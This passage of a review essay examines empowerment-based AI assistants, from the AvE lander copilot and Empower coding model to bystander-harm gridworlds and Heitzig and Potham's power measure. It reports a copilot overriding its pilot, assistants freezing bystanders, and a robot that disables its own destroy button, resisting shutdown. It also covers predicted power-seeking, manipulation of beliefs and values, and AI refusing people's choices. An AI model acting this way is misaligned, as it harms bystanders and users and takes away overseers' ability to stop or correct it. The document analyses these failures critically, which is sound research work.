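The survey results are weaker. Participants answered seven questions about each copilot on a seven-point scale, and only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons: they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). The average ratings for having sufficient control over the lander were 4.7 and 3.6 (corrected p = 0.175). This was arguably the most important question, since the method aims to give people control.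 Comments suggest the result was unclear partly because the copilot took over some of the sideways steering to provide stability.

A simulated pilot that chose the wrong action 30% of the time benefited most from the bonus. It landed in 11.6% of rounds on its own, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot trained with the bonus. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the bonus made almost no difference (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it).

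If the empowerment coefficient is too high, the copilot overrides the player and hovers, which prevents the landing. A lander in the air can still go in many directions, while one on the ground cannot, so the copilot preserves those options even when the player is trying to land.

### Learning effective empowerment

Random trajectories are a crude way to estimate influence, and they get worse as the world grows. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers and colleagues instead train an assistant to estimate effective empowerment from what a person actually does. The assistant's reward at each step approximates:

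log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

Here s is the present state, a is the person's action, and s⁺ is a state from a random number of steps later. For the light switch set by tossing a coin, the probability that the lamp will be on is ½ before the toss and 1 once the switch is on, so the reward is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The average reward is the mutual information between the action and the future state.

The assistant estimates the ratio by contrastive learning. One neural network converts the present situation into a list of numbers, and another converts a future state into a list of the same length. Training increases the match between each situation and the future that followed it, and reduces its match with futures from other moments. The strength of the match then reflects how much more likely that future is in this situation than in general. Myers and colleagues train one version with the person's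 action and one without it, and the difference in match strength between the two gives the reward.

The assistant has to plan ahead to use this reward well. A version that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse than one that also counted the person's influence at later steps.

### What the theory guarantees

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, E, and the average reward J that the human obtains:

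J ≥ (e/β) · √E

Here e is Euler's number, and β measures how reliably the human chooses better actions over worse ones. The result assumes that the human's possible reward functions are spread uniformly, with no kind of outcome more likely to matter than another. It also assumes that every state is reachable, that the human's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, and that the horizon is very long.

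Even then, the bound applies to the average over all those possible rewards, so a particular person could still do badly. Greater empowerment raises this lower bound, but the actual average may already be well above it and need not rise.

The long horizon also changes what the mutual information means. In the proof, the direct effect of any single action fades with time, but the action still gives information about the distant future because it reveals which goal the human is pursuing. This is quite different from control in the intuitive sense. The theorem is not a guarantee for ordinary assistants, which work over short horizons with people whose goals are far from uniform.

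### Results with simulated people

Myers and colleagues made AvE's gridworld harder by adding blocks. With two blocks, their method learned more slowly than AvE but ended with similar rewards. With more blocks, up to ten, their method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They also tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where it worked with a simulated partner that imitated human players. The scores are average rewards in three kitchens:

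| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The most useful comparison is with the random assistant, which the new method beat by 21% to 40%. AvE and reward inference (a relative of goal inference that estimates the partner's whole reward function) did about as well as the random assistant at best. In the Cramped Room both did far worse, so a poor assistant can hinder its partner more than one that moves aimlessly. In the Coordination Ring, the new assistant followed its partner's lead instead of finishing the dish that was closest to done. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion, even though a second pot was nearly full.

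No real people took part in these experiments. The method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions and to learn by trial and error while working with them. Each experiment had only one person to help, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to increase one person's empowerment can reduce a bystander's control.

A more basic problem is that people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might discourage them from becoming parents. AvE's copilot failed in the same way, on a smaller scale, when it hovered.

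*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises channel capacity as a measure of human power because it doesn't account for whether people can achieve goals or for the limits of their rationality. The paper proposes measuring people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without estimating which ones they have now. This measure is close to Turner's preferred measure of an agent's power, and it addresses the objection that many distinguishable outcomes may be worthless. It would probably still count the couple's missed holidays as a loss, since taking them is a possible goal.

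### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to continue a program only while the next text is predictable, so the assistant writes the routine code and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

The training data are finished programs. The method cuts each program at a random point and has a language model calculate how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. It then selects the longest continuation, of i tokens (words or parts of words), that satisfies:

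−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

The assistant learns to produce that continuation and then stop. The threshold η sets how much uncertainty the method allows. If each token in the continuation has a 90% probability, a threshold of 0.32 allows two tokens and a threshold of 4 allows 26. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in their simulations and 4 in their study with people, so the assistant in the study with people could write much longer continuations.

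The rule rests on an upper bound on effective empowerment. Given the text so far, the information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text is:

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is easy to predict, H(next token) is small, so the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total", "result" or "x" is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does. Empower would still leave this choice to the programmer. The raft example has a similar problem, because both methods keep the first entropy in the formula for mutual information and drop the second.

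The entropy estimate is also rough, because it uses one sample of text and takes its probabilities from a language model rather than from the programmer. When the model gives the usual text a high probability but the programmer wants something unusual, the assistant will still write the usual text.

### The evidence for Empower

Eighteen people took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. One was trained with Empower, and the other had no extra training but could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

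| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

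The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as was the difference in acceptance (p = 0.0002), but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. They each accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so they seem to have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less, not because it helped them more. They may have made fewer deletions with Empower only because its suggestions were shorter. The other assistant also had no training in when to stop, so the study can't separate the effect of the predictability rule from the effect of any training that makes suggestions shorter and rarer.

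The simulations included that comparison. Ellis and colleagues had a larger language model play the programmer on 554 contest problems, and compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
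| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower scored highest every time, although its two-point lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The original abstract, from October 2025, gave an average improvement of 192% over an assistant with ordinary training. Only Llama-3.1-8B comes near that figure in the detailed results, and the figure is missing from the abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The simulated programmers always worked with an assistant, so the higher scores could mean that Empower helped more or that it got in the way less.

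All of these results come from short, contest-style problems and assistants with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Language models wrote the "human" programs in the training data. In larger projects, a routine-looking line can commit the programmer to a design that is hard to change, and a rule based on predictability would let the assistant write that line.

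## Checking whom an empowering assistant helps and harms

An assistant that works well for one user in a test may still do harm when other people are present or when the user wants something unusual. Before trusting it, a developer should check whether it harms others, whether its measure of control accurately reflects what people can achieve, and whether more control is what the user needs.

### Harm to bystanders

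In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues put three agents in a gridworld: a user, an assistant and a bystander, whom the assistant affects but does not serve. Bystander disempowerment is a fall in the bystander's effective empowerment, compared with what it would be under a reference assistant:

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If D is positive, the bystander has lost influence.

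Measures such as relative reachability can miss this loss, because a state can stay reachable when the bystander can no longer influence whether it is reached. Suppose an assistant takes over a lift and sends it to every floor on its own schedule. The bystander can still get to every floor, but pressing the buttons makes no difference, so the buttons give the bystander no effective empowerment.

Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough and its other effects do not make up for the loss. This result nearly follows from adding up the bystander's gains and losses, and it does not establish how often a trained assistant will help the user in this way. To find out, they built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal by the shortest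 path, earn a reward on arrival and then get a new goal elsewhere.

They generated 400 random layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each of four assistants with different abilities. The program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's route. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to get the user to the goal. They call the second method goal inference, but this assistant observes the user's goal directly and so never guesses wrong. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

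| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two methods differ significantly only in the last two rows. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so its help hurts the bystander less often.

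The goal-inference assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it learned to treat the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. They suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by changing that assumption and retraining the assistant.

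Any fall in the bystander's influence counts toward these rates, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on that influence could still reduce it in about half of the layouts by chance. Rates between 43% and 61% are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, while 96% is strong evidence.

The results also depend on the reference assistant, which chooses its actions at random and so presumably freezes the bystander fairly often in the last row. An assistant could look good by comparison just by freezing the bystander less, which makes the 27% less reassuring and the 96% more concerning.

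Yang and colleagues looked at the layouts with the most disempowerment, which show more clearly how the harm comes about. In one, an empowerment assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the comparison is with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. The bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing. A developer who thinks an assistant owes bystanders no help would want to compare against the assistant that does nothing.

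The experiments also fall short of the definition. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each of the person's possible next moves, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random until three steps have passed. It measures how much the person's final position reveals about that first move. The assistant's trained behaviour affects the estimate only through the situations it leads to. The estimate would therefore miss the harm done by an assistant that made the lift buttons useless by ignoring them, which is the kind of harm the definition was supposed to catch. It also misses losses that take more than three steps to appear, and the simulated bystander never learns to avoid the assistant.

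### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried it in 110 separate layouts where each person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This rate is far higher than in the main experiment, so it depends on the kind of layout.

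Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less (p < 0.001 for both). A person who pays for an assistant may not accept a lower reward.

The equal weights in the sum are also arbitrary, since no experiment can establish how much a stranger's control should count relative to the user's. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do. The sum ignores inequality, because 3 bits for one person and 1 for another give the same total as 2 bits each.

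### Measuring what people can achieve

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, replaces empowerment with a different measure. They point out that empowerment neglects goals and human error, covers only one person, and offers no way to combine the empowerment of several people. Their replacement has four steps.

The robot starts with a long list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states that would satisfy the person. For each goal, the robot calculates the chance C that the person would attain it, using a model of how a person with that goal would behave, including their mistakes. Each step of delay reduces C slightly.

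The robot then combines the chances into the person's individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C²

The sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. An exponent above 1 favours reliable options over a larger number of unreliable ones. With an exponent of 2 and ignoring delay, two certain goals give log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

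The third step combines the power of everyone in the population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the total favours the less powerful. If ξ is 1, for example, the total is 1.0 when two people have 2 bits each, but 0.68 when one has 3 bits and the other has 1. If the second person stayed at 1 bit, increasing the first person's power without limit would only bring the total back up towards 1.0.

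Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this limit. If everyone has 1 bit, no gain to k other people can justify taking away one person's last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That maximum is one other person for ξ = 1 and seven for ξ = 3. They admit that this protection may seem extreme, but defend it as a kind of minimal individual right. In a large population, small gains to many people can still outweigh one person's loss unless ξ is high.

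Finally, the robot combines the totals over future moments, preferring steady and predictable power, and chooses its actions by soft maximisation. It usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes picks others, and the designer sets how strongly it favours the best one. Heitzig and Potham recommend some randomness because the robot's model of the world may be wrong and their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power.

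### What follows from the new measure

One of their proofs concerns how many options a robot should offer. Suppose a person is 7.4 times as likely to choose the option they want as each other option. They get the one they want 60% of the time when there are six options, but only 28% of the time when there are twenty.

| Number of options | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's individual power (bits) |
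|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 0.65 |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer because it is defined as a maximum that doesn't depend on the person's ability to choose. The new measure peaks at about six options for this person, and would peak at more for someone who chooses more carefully.

Human mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, C is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises C to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because it adds delay and another chance for error. Heitzig and Potham also prove that a robot able to make binding promises about its future behaviour will generally do so, because a person can plan better around a predictable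 robot.

The result about switching the robot off is less welcome. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use one of the buttons or gains too much from the robot's help.

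In a simulation where the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, the robot accepts the pause button only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. That limit may be too high, because the calculation uses the number of bits as the base, whereas the paper's definitions use it in the exponent. Under those definitions, with ξ and the matching parameter for inequality over time both set to 1, the limit would be about 1 in 1,000. In both cases, a more useful robot is less willing to let the person stop it.

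These are proofs about small, idealised cases. Heitzig and Potham also prove that most of their formulas follow from lists of conditions, such as that a goal nobody can reach adds nothing to power. Someone who rejects a condition can reject the formula that follows from it. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula for C partly because it was simple.

The paper's other claims about the robot's behaviour are only predictions. The robot is expected to follow social norms, divide resources fairly evenly and hesitate to give people the means to harm themselves or others. It might also gain more power for itself than for the people it helps, or give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make cooperation harder. The paper has no experiments with trained systems or human participants, and leaves tests and faster estimation methods to a planned companion paper.

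The list of possible goals may be the weakest part. If a designer splits one goal into ten variants, the sum counts it up to ten times, so a careless or dishonest designer can make a robot look more empowering than it is. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal. The designer then no longer chooses the list, but the result still depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

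They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the robot learns, which would combine empowerment with goal inference. Another suggestion is to let the robot serve its user as usual but forbid it to take actions that would lower everyone's combined long-term power. This would suit the bystander problem because the assistant would not have to divide its help equally between its user and strangers.

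### Whether more control is what people need

A better measure would not settle whether an AI should aim to give people more control. Jacob Cannell argued that this aim is nearly sufficient in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on the web forum LessWrong. He relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means to them, such as wealth, health and knowledge. He reasoned that an AI could secure these for people without knowing what they will eventually use them for, so safe AI "simply needs to empower us".

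The argument is strongest for the distant future. People's values change, and errors in predicting them grow over decades, but the means to pursue values should remain useful. Cannell claims that, for a wide class of values, the plan that maximises a person's power approaches the plan that best serves their values as the planner gives more weight to the distant future. He also cites gridworld experiments by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an assistant that tried to keep another agent's options open unlocked a door and stepped out of the way. But with a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent's path to stop it from entering an area with fewer options.

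The argument for the claim about long-term plans is an outline rather than a full proof. Ji and colleagues' formal result on a similar question holds only under a strong condition on people's goals.

Several replies to the post criticize the mathematical definition. One commenter imagined a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different outcome, so the person has enormous empowerment but no way to bring about what they want.

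Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case well. If the box has 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the person can't break the code, empowerment is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of attaining any particular outcome, so their individual power by this measure is −10 bits.

Other objections apply to almost any measure of control. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI whose goal is for people to be powerful will oppose them using that power, because using it often means giving some up. Another commenter gave examples of people choosing to give up control, such as tourists on a deep submarine trip and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and also pointed to AvE's hovering copilot.

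Cannell accepts part of this objection. He says empowerment stands in only for people's long-term interests, and that an AI should learn their short-term wishes separately, which is why the title says "almost". He blames the hovering on the game's short horizon, since a pilot with limited fuel and a life to return to would keep more options by landing. The commenter replied that nobody knows where to draw the line between short and long term. An AI that looks only a little way ahead hovers, and one that looks very far ahead never lets people spend their money.

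The concession weakens Cannell's proposal considerably, because most of what people ask of an assistant is short-term and still requires goal inference. Empowerment might then be useful mainly as a check on plans with distant consequences.

An AI could also make people powerful by changing what they want. Steiner argues that, whatever values people start with, the AI could gradually turn them into people who want power for its own sake. Cannell replies that a very capable AI could gain wealth for people more easily than it could change them, and that it must preserve a person's identity for that person's future empowerment to mean anything. Steiner answers that the AI would preserve only as much of the person's identity as it had to. This seems right, because a person can remain recognisably the same while losing interest in friends or music, and the empowerment measure would not reflect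 the loss.

Researchers can already test assistants for mild versions of such behaviour. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated requests to see whether they would, for example, ask clarifying questions, leave important decisions to the user and respect unusual values. Support for human agency was low to moderate, with average scores ranging from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

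A commenter called JenniferRM asked what an empowering AI would do if a person decided to die after centuries of a good life. Cannell says it would aim to prevent the death, and argues that any well-aligned AI would do the same, because most people who want to die would prefer relief from their suffering if they could have it. JenniferRM objects more broadly that an AI that always aims to maximize a person's power will resist even a small reduction in it. If people have to overpower the AI or bargain with it to get something they may legitimately want, JenniferRM argues, the design has failed.

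Cannell answers that an AI that wants people to have power would also give them power over itself. Heitzig and Potham's two-button example counts against relying on this, since their robot aims at human power but still usually disables the button that would destroy it. People might also notice the problem late, since Cannell expects an AI that seeks power for humans to behave at first very much like one that seeks power for itself.
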